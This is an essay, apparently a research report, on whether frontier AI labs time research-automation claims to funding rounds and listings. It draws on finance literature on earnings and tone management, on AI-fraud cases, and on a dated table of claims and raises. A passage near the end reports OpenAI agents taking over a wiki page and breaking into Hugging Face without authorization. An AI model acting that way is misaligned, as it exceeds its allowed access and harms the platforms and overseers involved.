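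Part of the gap between large and small companies arose because the link between coverage and later returns became more positive for small ones. This is hard to explain, because the reform did much less for them. Robertson thinks investors were adjusting to the new rules and did so correctly for small companies but not for large ones. Another possibility is that something else changed for small companies at about the same time, which would make them a poor comparison group.

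There is good evidence that companies time their share sales too. Hemmings and colleagues describe a study in which Korajczyk, Lucas and McDonald found that companies tend to sell shares just after publishing earnings or an annual report. The longer a company waits after such a report, the more its share price falls when it announces the sale, as their theory predicts.

I think share buybacks give better evidence of intent than share sales, because a company buying its own shares benefits from a low price instead of a high one. Shroff and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Brockman, Khurana and Martin, who found that managers released more bad news before buybacks and more good news after them. A general wish to keep investors informed doesn't easily explain this pattern, since it would lead managers to release good news before buybacks just as readily.

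Mergers offer another test, because a company that pays for an acquisition with its own shares needs a high share price on the days that determine how many shares it must hand over. Robertson cites Ahern and Sosyura (2014), who found that such buyers generated more news stories in that period and that their share prices rose briefly. So at least some managers time news to move the share price. The news may still be true, and we can't tell from either result how common this is among companies that sell new shares.

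### Do investors see through inflated earnings?

Profits are easier to study than press releases because researchers can estimate what a company would have reported without manipulation. Profits depend partly on managers' judgment. Suppose a company sells $100 million of goods on credit in December. If it expects 5% of that money never to be paid, it subtracts $5 million from this year's profit. If it assumes 2%, it subtracts $2 million and reports $3 million more profit. If 5% does go unpaid, the company has to subtract the other $3 million from next year's profit.

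Accountants call such adjustments accruals. Researchers estimate the normal level from similar companies and treat the rest as discretionary, meaning it probably reflects the managers' choices. The estimate is rough, so an honest but unusual company can look as if it is manipulating its accounts.

Teoh, Welch and Wong (1998), in *Earnings management and the underperformance of seasoned equity offerings*, found that issuers who used these adjustments to report higher profits before a sale had lower profits and worse share returns afterwards. The link between discretionary accruals and later returns was stronger for issuers than for other companies. They concluded that investors had naively extrapolated the inflated earnings.

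In an earlier version, *Earnings Management and The Post-Issue Underperformance in Seasoned Equity Offerings* (Welch, Teoh and Wong, 1995), the quarter of issuers with the most aggressive accounting underperformed by 48% over four years. The most conservative quarter underperformed by 7%, which was not statistically significant. Among accruals, only the short-term adjustments that managers could most easily control reliably predicted returns. This makes it less likely that the result arises simply because fast-growing companies have both high accruals and poor returns.

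Rangan (1998), in *Earnings management and the performance of seasoned equity offerings*, similarly found that manipulation in the year around an offering predicted later changes in earnings and returns. According to Jo and Kim, Rangan also found that manipulation peaked in the quarters just after the announcement. This timing fits the incentives of insiders waiting out a lock-up, which often lasts 90 to 180 days. A company whose earnings collapse right after a sale also risks a lawsuit. A raise window that closes when the company gets its money may therefore be too short.

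Shivakumar (2000), in *Do firms mislead investors by overstating earnings before seasoned equity offerings?*, agreed that issuers inflate their earnings. But he found that when a company announces an offering, investors infer that it has done so and mark down its shares to match. He attributed the earlier evidence that investors were fooled to badly specified tests.

Tests of long-run returns are fragile because nobody knows precisely what a share should have earned. If the benchmark is off by five percentage points a year, the error adds up to nearly a fifth of the share's value after four years. However, the same error for every issuer wouldn't explain why the aggressive quarter of issuers did so much worse than the conservative quarter. The benchmark would have to be wrong by different amounts for the two groups, perhaps because one was riskier. Shivakumar's evidence comes from price moves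 within days of the announcement, and the benchmark barely matters over so short a period.

I suspect investors correct for much of the inflation at the announcement, but not always all of it. Lang and Lundholm's results also suggest this.

Shivakumar's explanation of why companies inflate their earnings is close to Stein's model, in which investors would mark down an honest company by the same amount. Shivakumar concludes that issuers may not intend to mislead anyone. Accruals alone can't show whether they do, because a company that hopes to fool investors will make the same adjustments as one that expects investors to see through them.

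For readers of a company's claims, when they learn about the share sale matters more than what the company intended. Even if Shivakumar is right, anyone who bought shares between the release of the inflated earnings and the announcement of the sale paid too much. Buyers of the new shares did not, because the company had announced the sale before they paid. As long as a private round stays secret, the public is in the same position as the earlier buyers.

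Companies can also change what they do, rather than how they account for it. For instance, they can cut research spending or offer discounts to bring sales forward. Similarly, a lab that wanted to report more agent-workdays could tell staff to run more agents.

### The tone of what companies say

Counting disclosures misses changes in their content, which Hemmings and colleagues raise as a possible problem with Lang and Lundholm's study. The companies with steady disclosure also saw their share prices rise before the sale, and they may have been publishing the same number of announcements in more optimistic language. The criticism seems a little strong, since Lang and Lundholm did look at optimism, and Shroff and colleagues credit them with finding more of it in press releases before offerings. But with 41 companies and subjective ratings, they could have missed a good deal.

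Huang, Teoh and Zhang (2014), in *Tone Management*, measured the tone of companies' earnings press releases. A company with good results will naturally use more positive words, so they built a statistical model of how positive each release should be, given the company's performance, risk and complexity. They treated any positivity beyond that as a sign that the company was managing its tone.

Huang and colleagues found that unusually positive language predicted lower earnings and cash flows, although investors reacted well to it at first. If managers had been optimistic because of good news that wasn't yet in the accounts, their companies' results should have improved. Hemmings and colleagues report that such language was especially common around share offerings and may inflate prices for up to six months.

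Comparing what companies said with what happened next comes closer to showing that they mislead investors than counting press releases does. It still can't distinguish managers who exaggerate from managers who believe their own optimism. Sincere optimism is a serious possibility at AI labs, where many of the people who make bold claims about automated research have believed in it for years.

Cautious language can also inform investors, even when a lawyer wrote it for a company that could be sued for its optimism. *Seasoned equity issuers' prospectus filings* (2022) examined how the wording of issuers' SEC filings changed between the first version and the last. When a company added more negative, uncertain or hedging words, its shares tended to do worse afterwards, and the price took time to reflect the bad news. Companies also seemed to use more cautious language when their risk of a lawsuit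 was higher.

Hemmings and colleagues think that tone helps to explain why companies so often sell shares when the price is high. Many companies sell shares because they urgently need cash, so they can't wait until investors overvalue them, as the usual explanation assumes. Hemmings and colleagues argue that these companies decide to sell first and then talk the price up. This seems to fit frontier labs quite well, because they need a great deal of money on a schedule set by their computing bills. It is less clear that a lab needs to talk the price up when investors are already competing to invest.

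### Talk about AI

Investors seem to reward listed companies for talking about AI. A September 2025 paper in the *International Review of Financial Analysis* found unusually high share returns for companies that made their first substantive AI disclosures in an annual report, according to the consultancy Keystone. This gives companies a reason to mention AI before selling shares, but it doesn't show that they do so for that reason or that they exaggerate. An accurate disclosure should also raise the share price if AI will make the company more profitable.

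According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), the data engineering company Innodata was accused in early 2024 of exaggerating the role of AI in its business. The accusation came from a short seller, who profits if the share price falls. The share price dropped by 30% and investors filed a class action. The drop shows that investors cared about Innodata's claims about AI, but it doesn't show that the accusation was correct.

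Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s 700% Increase in AI Disclosures Sets Stage for Litigation* counted 23 AI-related actions that the SEC had brought in federal court since 2000. Most involved promotional schemes or supposed stock market listings that never happened. Only three involved public companies, all small. Exaggerated AI claims and attempts to sell shares evidently go together in outright fraud, but these cases provide little evidence about large companies with real products. Regulators also tend to pursue the cases they can prove, and proving that a product doesn't exist is much easier than proving that a research team is three times faster rather than four.

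A proper test would resemble the work on tone. A researcher could compare how often companies mention AI before an offering and at other times, with similar companies that aren't selling shares as a control, and then check whether the AI products or savings they had described appeared. More mentions alone would be weak evidence, since almost every company has talked more about AI in recent years.

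### What carries over to unlisted labs

Most of the tests in this section can't be applied to an unlisted lab, because it has no daily share price. Researchers can't see whether its shares fall when it announces a round, or whether traders agree more after it publishes a figure. Its valuation changes only when it sells shares, and the investors who negotiate the price have often seen confidential information. If the valuation doubles between two rounds, we can't tell how much of the increase came from a public claim about automated research.

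Without quarterly filings, researchers also have no standard record to compare a lab's claims with. Teoh and colleagues could estimate normal accruals because thousands of companies report their earnings under the same rules. No such rules exist for reporting how much AI speeds up research, so each lab chooses its own measures and can stop publishing them at any time.

Comparison companies are also scarce. Shroff and colleagues could match each issuer with a similar company that wasn't selling shares, but there are only a few frontier labs, and they often raise money in the same months. And if 338 offerings were too few to detect moderate hyping, the funding rounds of a handful of labs are certainly too few, at least for any test based on returns.

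The findings may also carry over poorly to AI labs. Shroff and colleagues attribute the difference between their results and Lang and Lundholm's to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which tightened financial reporting after a series of accounting scandals. In separate work, they found signs of hyping before the act but none after it. If they are right, an unlisted lab may be more like a company in 1992 than one in 2006, because most of the act's requirements apply only to companies that report to the SEC. But investors in a large private round are usually professionals who can demand to see the data, which small shareholders in 1992 could not do.

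Some of the methods work without a share price. Anyone can count a lab's claims and compare the number with the lab's usual rate, allowing for legally quiet periods. They can also check whether the lab keeps publishing a figure after the money arrives. In Jo and Kim's data, the companies whose disclosure soon fell back were the ones that manipulated their earnings most. A lab that reports the same measure every quarter, even when it gets worse, deserves more trust than one that produces a new measure before each round.

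Lang and Lundholm's results suggest paying particular attention to claims made before employee share sales and before listings in which existing holders can sell. In those sales, some of the people who produce or approve the claims may receive the money themselves.

Some of these obstacles no longer apply to Anthropic. Its shares have begun trading, as InsiderPrint reported, so the company now has a daily share price and will have to publish quarterly accounts. Researchers will be able to see how investors react to its next research-automation claims, although they will need many more than one or two to learn much. Rangan's results suggest starting with the months before the lock-ups end.

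## Evidence from private companies and lightly regulated fundraising

An unlisted company should gain little by exaggerating to professional investors if they carefully check its internal figures before investing. We can start to judge how much these checks matter by looking at markets where buyers check hardly anything.

### Token offerings

In a token offering, or initial coin offering, a venture raises money by selling digital tokens and describes its plans in a document called a white paper. Buyers can trade the tokens if an exchange later lists them. *Entrepreneurial Finance and Moral Hazard* (Momtaz, 2019) reports more than 4,500 offerings in 2018 alone. No institution reliably checked white papers in advance or punished ventures that exaggerated in them.

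Momtaz argues that most token buyers invest too little to justify investigating a venture themselves. Someone who puts in $1,000 won't spend $5,000 on checking a venture, even if 10,000 such buyers would benefit from the result. Exaggeration should therefore help ventures raise money until the tokens start trading. After that, it should hurt them, because the market price combines what all the buyers know.

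Momtaz used language-analysis software to measure exaggeration in the white papers of 495 token offerings. Ventures that exaggerated raised significantly more money in significantly less time, but they were also more likely to fail. Once trading began, their tokens had lower initial returns. Their prices also swung more at first and then settled, as if buyers were learning what the ventures were worth.

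The lower initial returns don't prove that buyers overpaid. If two ventures' tokens are each worth $1, and the honest venture sells its tokens for 80 cents while the exaggerating one sells them for $1, the honest venture's buyers gain 25% and the other's gain nothing, but nobody has overpaid. The higher failure rate is better evidence that the exaggerated white papers were misleading. But software can only analyze a white paper's wording, and a badly run venture might write in an inflated style and fail for unrelated reasons.

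Some ventures may even prefer investors who don't check their claims. Phua, Sang and colleagues, in *Trust, but verify*, studied snapshots of 5,935 token offerings and concluded that issuers used misrepresentation to screen for naive investors. A claim that is easy to disprove puts off careful investors, who might have caused trouble later. This strategy wouldn't suit a frontier lab, because it could hardly raise tens of billions of dollars from naive investors alone.

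### Compulsory AI disclosure on Kickstarter

Small buyers aren't always impressed by AI projects. On the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, people pledge money to a project, usually in return for the product rather than for shares. In August 2023, Kickstarter began requiring creators to explain how their projects used AI. In *How to Disclose?*, Wang and Liang (2026) compared projects that mentioned AI with those that didn't, using 35,832 projects that ended within about a year of the change. After the change, AI-related projects raised 39.8% less money and attracted 23.9% fewer backers than they would have had they followed the same trend as other projects. The estimates imply that AI-related projects went from raising about 25% more than similar projects to raising about 25% less.

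Projects that disclosed AI use lost less if the creator explained that use in detail or wrote in a personal, candid way, and lost more if the tone was very positive. In an online experiment, Wang and Liang found that an overly positive tone made people more likely to suspect the creator of making deceptive claims about AI, which made the creator seem less competent.

The new rule may not explain the whole fall. Wang and Liang's keywords flagged about 15% of projects as AI-related, but only about 6% of projects after the rule disclosed any use of AI, so many projects in the AI-related group probably disclosed nothing. Backers may have come to dislike AI-made work during that year, although the two groups had followed similar trends in the year before. The study measures only how much money projects raised, so it can't show whether the most enthusiastic creators were exaggerating.

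The reactions of Kickstarter backers who don't want AI-generated art in a board game are weak evidence of how investors in an AI company would react. Investors might share the backers' distrust of enthusiasm, but Momtaz's token buyers seem to have rewarded exaggeration. The token buyers may have differed because they could hope to resell at a higher price to someone who believed the white paper, while Kickstarter backers mostly had to accept whatever the creator delivered.

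### Two startups that misled professionals

Nate, a New York startup, offered a shopping app that was supposed to use AI to complete purchases on any retailer's website. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised over $42 million by making false claims about this technology.

In February 2020, an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger how often Nate's automation needed a person to step in. He replied that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, "assuming we had a user base that fairly represents the entire world", and more than 99% of the time for the company's target customers. The SEC alleges that workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing nearly every order by hand. The fund invested $4 million in Nate in April and another $5.4 million in the next round.

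The fund had also tried the app itself. The SEC alleges that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a list of potential investors' email addresses so that staff could quickly complete those investors' orders by hand. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* alleges that he also restricted access to a dashboard showing the automation rate, calling the data a trade secret. In June 2021 an employee told him the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate completed a round of about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his own shares to one of the investors.

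A year later The Information published an article that cast doubt on Nate's use of AI. Saniger couldn't complete another round, and the company closed in January 2023. Prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025, and he pleaded not guilty, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025). The allegations remain unproven. The law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* describes the case as the first about AI disclosures to head for trial instead of a settlement, with a status conference scheduled for November 5, 2026.

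Joonko, another startup, claimed to use AI to match employers with job candidates from underrepresented groups. The SEC's *Complaint* (2024) alleges that Joonko's founder, Ilit Raz, misled at least 27 investors, including individuals, who put in at least $21 million. Raz told one investor that the technology used "seven different AI algorithms", and said in a public interview in March 2023 that its matching was "automated from end to end". The SEC alleges that Joonko didn't use the processes she described.

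Joonko's investors also did due diligence, asking for customer lists, bank records and references. The SEC alleges that Raz forged the lists, altered the bank statements and supplied references at companies that weren't customers. She reported annual recurring revenue of $2.2 million for 2021, but the SEC says it was no more than $100,000. The fraud came to light in 2023, after Joonko's finance chief refused to show directors some of the company's financial documents.

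Raz has pleaded guilty to securities fraud and faces up to 20 years in prison, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Joonko CEO pleads guilty to $27 million securities fraud* (September 2026). The article describes her false claims about customers and revenue, so her plea may not resolve the SEC's allegations about the AI.

These cases show that professional checks can fail even on a claim as simple as how often a person has to step in. But both founders had unusual control over the evidence. Saniger allegedly told the engineers working on automation not to discuss the state of the AI with other employees. A frontier lab would find it much harder to fake its usage logs without many people noticing.

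A lab could more easily copy Saniger's phrasing. He gave a success rate for an imaginary set of users, which a company can do without forging anything. So checking a lab's claim requires finding out which tasks, staff or code it covers, as well as whether the number is correct.

The cases provide less evidence on whether companies use public claims to attract professional investors. Saniger and Raz misled their investors mainly in meetings, emails and slide decks. Raz's interview about end-to-end automation appeared about nine months after Joonko's last big round.

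### Why these cases can't show how common exaggeration is

Other examples from Quinn Emanuel include Theranos, which raised more than $700 million while allegedly misrepresenting its blood-testing technology, and Kubient, an advertising company. Kubient claimed in its listing documents that its AI product had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data, when according to the SEC there was no data. Its former chief executive pleaded guilty in a related criminal case and was sentenced to a year and a day. Quinn Emanuel also cites a count of AI-related private class actions, which rose from seven in 2023 to 15 in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

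None of this establishes what fraction of all companies exaggerate when they raise money. Suppose 10,000 startups raise money with claims about AI, and the authorities catch ten that exaggerated. If they catch half of all exaggerators, 20 startups exaggerated, or 0.2%. If they catch one in 200, 2,000 did, or 20%. The number of cases can also rise while the fraction stays the same, because more companies are talking about AI or lawyers are paying more attention.

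Whether a company is caught exaggerating depends heavily on what happens to it later. If Nate's engineers had built working AI by the end of 2020, investors would have had little reason to check what Saniger had said that February. Companies that exaggerate and then succeed are probably underrepresented among the known cases. Investors who lose money also have a reason to sue over statements that were merely optimistic, so failed companies may be overrepresented.

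This bias could be large for AI labs because their technology improves quickly. A lab that overstates its automation in March may have made the claim true by September, and by then few people will care whether it was true when investors were deciding what to pay.

### Investors who can see inside the company

There is a good argument that labs don't publish research-automation claims to impress investors. Someone considering a billion-dollar investment can ask for internal data and question the researchers, so a blog post should make little difference. In Joonko's last big round, two venture firms supplied about $15 million of the $17 million (88%), which suggests how concentrated the money can be. If labs' private rounds are similar, most of the money comes from investors with good access, and the public claims are probably for customers, recruits and policymakers.

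This argument works best for usage figures, because an investor with access to a lab's records could check how much of its code AI wrote. Access helps much less with estimates of speed-up, because even the lab doesn't know how fast its staff would have worked without AI. Internal data can make a forecast look more or less plausible, but they can't settle it. For speed-up estimates and forecasts, professional investors may not know much more than an informed outsider.

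Labs also have better reasons than Nate did to keep some data secret, especially from investors who own shares in a competitor. An investor might have to accept the lab's own summary, which could use the same measures and wording as the public post.

Investors who don't believe a lab's claim may still pay more because of it if they expect to sell to people who do. Suppose an investor thinks a lab is worth $800 billion but expects buyers in a public listing to value it at $1 trillion. The investor could buy in at a $900 billion valuation and still expect to make about 11%. The lab's public claims would then have raised the price of a private round even though no one investing in it believed them. This could realistically have happened in Anthropic's May 2026 round, which came just before the company submitted its draft listing documents.

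Small investors in private rounds are the obvious candidates for the less informed buyers, but they may supply too little money to matter much. In Joonko's round, all the investors other than the two venture firms contributed a total of about $2 million. A lab that exaggerated mainly to attract a similar share of its funding would be taking a big risk.

People who buy second-hand shares from founders, staff or earlier investors may know even less. They sometimes buy through a middleman and may not know what the middleman paid. Law360's *Linqto Founder Engineered $450M 'Pre-IPO' Fraud, Feds Say* reports that prosecutors charged the founder of Linqto, a bankrupt platform for buying shares in companies before they list, over an alleged $450 million price-markup scheme. Buyers who can't learn the markup are unlikely to see a lab's research data. As with tender offers, insiders who want to sell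 have the most to gain from impressing these buyers. Raz agreed to sell 1.4 million of her Joonko shares for over $2 million, four months after the company's last big round.

Employees don't usually invest cash in funding rounds, but they may accept lower pay in exchange for shares. Researchers already at a lab can judge many of its claims from their own work. Job candidates from outside have to rely much more on what the lab has published, so exaggeration could help a lab hire people for lower pay even if it had no effect on investors.

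Lenders probably have less reason than shareholders to care about bold claims, because they are repaid the same loan and interest even if automated research doubles a lab's value. They still care whether the lab will survive, and can ask for financial information before they lend. A bank that lends to a data-center developer may be in a weaker position, because it depends on the lab paying its bills but may have no right to inspect the lab's records.

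Buyers in a stock market listing are probably the largest group with limited access. Anthropic set out to raise nearly as much in its listing as in its private round in May. Large institutions probably bought most of the shares, but even they would normally have had to rely on the prospectus and meetings with the company, without access to internal research logs.

Quiet-period rules push labs to make forecasts early, so a forecast meant for buyers in a public offering could easily fall close to a private round. A researcher might then wrongly assume that the lab was trying to impress its private investors.

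## The dated record of lab claims and capital raises

Anyone who looks for a research-automation claim near a capital raise will find one. We need to decide which claims and raises to count before looking at their dates, so that we don't pick only the pairs that fit a suspicion.

### What to count

The table below includes a claim if it meets four conditions:

- The lab published it, or one of the lab's founders, executives or research leaders made it in public. Leaks, investor decks and the prospectus don't count.
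- It concerns AI's part in AI research, either at that lab or, for forecasts, at leading labs in general.
- It gives a number or a date, or says that the lab has reached a named milestone.
- It has a date accurate to within a few days.

Everything a lab publishes on one day goes in one row, so that a long post can't count as five or six claims. A claim repeated on another day gets its own row, because presenting an old claim to a new audience is also publicity.

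The record dates a private raise to the day the company or its investors announced it, and a stock market listing to the day the company set the final share price. Submitting a draft prospectus doesn't count as a raise, since the company hasn't sold any shares yet.

Some statements narrowly fail these conditions. On May 7, 2026, the Anthropic Institute, a research group inside Anthropic, published an agenda that reported signs of AI speeding up AI research. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* treated this as a significant admission, but the statement it quoted has no number or date. The same week, the institute's head, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, made a forecast that qualifies because it has both.

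An experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026 is harder to classify. Agents built on Claude worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in a week, and Anthropic reported that the agents closed 97%. The table omits this experiment because it is a result from one project, not a statement about how much of Anthropic's research AI does. A looser rule would include it, adding a claim in the same month as two large investments in the company.

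### Seven claims

Companies letter their private rounds in order, and "Series H" in the table is the $65 billion round that Anthropic announced in May 2026.

| Date | Lab | Claim | Kind | Nearest raise before | Nearest raise after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 28, 2025 | OpenAI | AI research intern by September 2026; automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Forecast | Not listed | March 2026 round (124–154 days) |
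| Mar 20, 2026 | OpenAI | Same targets | Forecast (repeat) | March round, if already announced (0–19 days) | March round, if not yet announced (0–11 days) |
| May 7, 2026 | Anthropic | At least a 60% chance that an AI model fully trains its successor by the end of 2028 | Forecast | Google's investment (13 days) | Series H (21 days) |
| Jun 4, 2026 | Anthropic | Claude writes over 80% of merged code; engineers merge 8 times as much; research staff estimate 4 times the output | Usage, speed-up | Series H (7 days) | Listing (167 days) |
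| Jun 8, 2026 | OpenAI | AI may do a significant fraction of research by March 2028 | Forecast | March round (69–99 days) | Listing, no date set |
| Sep 6, 2026 | OpenAI | Research intern achieved; 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday | Milestone, usage | March round (159–189 days) | Listing, no date set |
| Sep 29, 2026 | OpenAI | "We now have an AI research intern"; models finish over a third of day-long research tasks alone | Milestone (repeat), usage | March round (182–212 days) | Listing, no date set |

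The ranges assume OpenAI could have announced its round on any day in March. That round is the first OpenAI raise in the table, so the October 2025 targets have no earlier raise to measure from.

The table is far from complete. It has no Anthropic claims from before May 2026 and none from Google, Meta or xAI, though these labs may have made claims it omits. So it can show how close in time particular claims were to particular raises, but not how often a lab talked about automation when it wasn't raising money.

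### Anthropic

Anthropic has made at least nine deals to sell shares since the start of 2025, some of them overlapping:

- Early 2025: Google invested $1 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $3.5B at $61.5B valuation to advance its AI research* (2025).
- March 3, 2025: Anthropic announced Series E, $3.5 billion at a valuation of $61.5 billion.
- September 2, 2025: Anthropic (2025) announced Series F, $13 billion at $183 billion.
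- November 18, 2025: Microsoft and Nvidia committed up to $15 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Nvidia to Invest Up to $15 Billion in Anthropic* (2025).
- February 12, 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced Series G, $30 billion at $380 billion.
- April 20, 2026: Amazon invested $5 billion and said it might add $20 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).
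- April 24, 2026: Google committed $10 billion, plus $30 billion if Anthropic hits performance targets, according to Bloomberg's *Google Plans to Invest Up to $40 Billion in Anthropic* (2026).
- May 28, 2026: Anthropic (2026) announced Series H, $65 billion at $965 billion.
- November 18, 2026: Anthropic priced its listing above the expected range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). It raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

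Adding up these amounts would count some money twice. Series G included part of what Microsoft and Nvidia had committed in November. Series H included $15 billion that large cloud companies had committed earlier, $5 billion of it from Amazon, so the new money came to about $50 billion. If the earlier $15 billion kept its April price, Anthropic's existing owners gained about five cents from each extra dollar added to the valuation in May. Using the headline amount would put that gain at six to seven cents.

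Anthropic's announcements of its Series E, F, G and H funding rounds contain no research-automation claims. They mostly describe customers and revenue, which was running at an annual rate of about $1 billion at the start of 2025, over $5 billion that August, $14 billion in February 2026 and $47 billion in May. The Series G announcement comes closest by quoting an outside estimate that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was writing 4% of public code changes on the code-sharing site GitHub, but that estimate is about Claude's users rather than Anthropic's research.

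The absence of automated research from these posts is only weak evidence that Anthropic wasn't using it to sell shares. Leaving it out seems odd if Anthropic thought investors would pay more for it, but investors had already agreed on the price by the time each post appeared. The posts were presumably for customers, recruits and perhaps the next round's investors. Anthropic may also have made claims about automation elsewhere in those weeks.

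Two of these rounds came soon after product launches. Series E followed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code, and Series G came a week after Claude Opus 4.6. This resembles the pattern Korajczyk, Lucas and McDonald described, in which companies prefer to sell shares just after important news. However, Microsoft and Nvidia had committed their money 86 days before Anthropic announced Series G, so the release of Opus 4.6 can't have attracted them.

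Investments from suppliers are a poor test of whether labs hype their claims to attract funding. When Microsoft and Nvidia committed to invest in Anthropic, Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft (Anthropic 2025). An investor that expects a large order in return has reasons to invest beyond the value of the shares. In April, Amazon and Google both invested in Anthropic at a $350 billion valuation, the same as February's pre-money valuation, although other investors were by then offering to invest at more than $800 billion. A research-automation claim in April is unlikely to have changed the price either company paid.

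### Clark's forecast and the June essay

The April investments were the last raises before Clark's forecast, but Series H is more relevant to its timing. Bloomberg reported the offers above $800 billion on April 21, 37 days before Anthropic announced the round. Clark spoke to Axios between those dates, so the case that he made his claim while investors were still negotiating is one of the strongest in the table.

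Even so, he can't have contributed much to the price. The final valuation was $900 billion before the new money, and investors had already made offers at a valuation of more than $800 billion. Most of the increase since February had happened before he spoke. Investors may also have settled on a price before May 7.

Clark told Axios that he wanted to get Anthropic ahead of what he saw as the next big question. Axios called the agenda partly a "positioning play" that would strengthen Anthropic's reputation as the responsible lab. The agenda also included questions about how to run a "fire drill" for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems suddenly improve themselves very fast, and whether AI companies and governments might slow the spread of AI through particular industries. This might have displeased an investor who wanted Anthropic to sell as much AI as possible.

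The institute promised in the agenda to publish more details of how AI had sped up Anthropic's work. *When AI builds itself* followed four weeks later, three days after Anthropic submitted a draft prospectus. The promise could explain the essay independently of the prospectus, but the institute hadn't promised a date, so Anthropic was free to choose one.

Anthropic published the essay a week after announcing Series H, too late to affect the round. It had polled its research staff in March, so it had their estimate of a fourfold increase in output at least 58 days before the announcement. If it had wanted to raise the price by impressing the public with the estimate, it could have published in April. It could also have shown the estimate to investors privately, in which case they knew it before the public did.

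If Anthropic did have investors in mind, it was more likely thinking of the listing. The essay gives figures for code output in the second quarter of 2026, although the quarter had 26 days left. Anthropic may have published early so that the figures would circulate well before lawyers restricted what it could say, but it may equally have wanted to influence a policy debate that was already under way.

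Readers will probably remember the eightfold figure, but the essay gives two different baselines for it. The introduction compares current code output with 2021–2025, while a later passage compares it with 2024 alone. Output per engineer was flat until 2024 and then rose in 2025, so an eightfold increase over the longer period would be a slightly larger gain.

### Anthropic's staff and the listing

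Anthropic employees could sell some of their shares in early 2026. Dataconomy reported that the price matched the company's Series G pre-money valuation. Inshorts, citing Bloomberg, reported in *Anthropic tender offer falls short as employees hold onto shares* that the sale was complete by early April, but that some investors got fewer shares than they had planned to buy because employees wanted to keep theirs until the listing.

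If employees had known that their company's claims were inflated, they should have been keen to sell. Their reluctance suggests that they thought the shares were worth more than the $350 billion valuation implied, and investors soon agreed. They may still have cared about publicity, since keeping their shares left them with a larger financial interest in the price at the listing and afterwards.

The table has no Anthropic claims in the 167 days before the listing, which is the company's largest raise. Quiet-period rules could explain the last few weeks of that gap, but not why it starts in June. Claims missing from the table could easily explain the earlier part.

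Anthropic wasn't short of cash when it listed. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but it had also committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing capacity. It therefore still had good reason to want a high share price. So did the existing shareholders who were selling alongside the company, as listed on the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). In Lang and Lundholm's sample, disclosure tended to increase most before offerings in which existing shareholders also sold.

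By mid-afternoon on the first day of trading, Anthropic's shares had lost more than half of their opening gain, but CBS News reported that they were still about 14% above the offer price. Anthropic could evidently have charged more for them. This doesn't rule out hype, because a company can exaggerate and still underprice its shares.

### OpenAI

OpenAI announced its targets for an AI research intern and an automated AI researcher on October 28, 2025, the day it completed its restructuring. The restructuring gave its business a more conventional corporate form and made it easier to sell shares. Investors were therefore probably paying attention, and bold targets could have helped OpenAI in its next funding round. But OpenAI also had an ordinary reason to explain its plans, because it had just reorganized.

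The next private round was OpenAI's, in March 2026. Bloomberg Government gives the valuation as $852 billion, and Your AI Reference (2026), a small website, puts the amount raised at $122 billion. If both figures are right, OpenAI sold about 14% of the company. By the logic of Beyer and Guttman's model, its existing owners would have gained about 14 cents for every dollar by which exaggeration led investors to overvalue the company. That is nearly three times the figure for Anthropic's owners in Series H, and the highest of the private rounds here.

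Arnett (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described a March 20 interview in which Pachocki repeated the same targets. The interview appeared within 19 days of the round's announcement, whichever announcement date is used. But investors had known the target dates for almost five months, so Pachocki gave them little new reason to pay more. If the table excluded repeated claims, it would have no OpenAI claim within two months of the round.

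OpenAI then made a forecast on June 8, in the essay by Altman and Pachocki that appeared alongside the filing notice. OpenAI had less control over the timing of the notice than over the essay, because it wrote that it had "recently" submitted the draft and was announcing it in expectation of a leak. It could have held the essay for another week, but it may have wanted to respond to Anthropic's essay, published four days earlier, while people were discussing the subject.

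OpenAI published a forecast in June but did not publish its usage figures until September. According to OpenAI, its agents' total working time was below that of its human researchers before June. A figure published on June 8 would probably have been at most slightly above one agent-workday per human workday. By mid-August the ratio was 3.1. Verrecchia's model predicts such a delay for a company that publishes a number only once it is good enough, whether or not the company is raising money. OpenAI might also have needed the summer to work out how to measure usage.

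### A deadline set eleven months earlier

In October 2025, OpenAI set September 2026 as its deadline for having an AI research intern. It would have had to say something that September even if it had no plans to sell shares. When OpenAI announced that it had the intern, it is therefore much less likely that it deliberately timed the news to coincide with a raise that autumn.

The deadline gave OpenAI a reason, apart from any fundraising, to judge its own results generously. By September it had to announce success, admit failure or say nothing, and it had defined success itself.

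OpenAI could still choose the day, and September 6, the Sunday of a US holiday weekend, was a strange choice for a company trying to reach as many investors as possible. OpenAI also published an essay by Pachocki, *An Alien Mind*, that day. Willison (2026) joked that it was apparently "RSI day at OpenAI", referring to recursive self-improvement, the idea of AI building better versions of itself.

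According to Fortune, evidence had also emerged late the previous week that a group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki page and that the company hadn't disclosed it. Its agents had earlier broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A detailed account of the company's internal activity could help answer complaints about secrecy. OpenAI's report described how it had paused some training and tightened its security, which a document written purely to excite investors would probably have left out.

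Altman repeated the claim on September 29 at OpenAI's annual developer conference. Constantin (2026), in *‘We now have an AI research intern’*, reported that he spoke to 2,500 developers and also launched a cheaper model and a $500 subscription. He was most obviously selling OpenAI's products. He told CNBC the same day that he had no timeline for a stock market listing.

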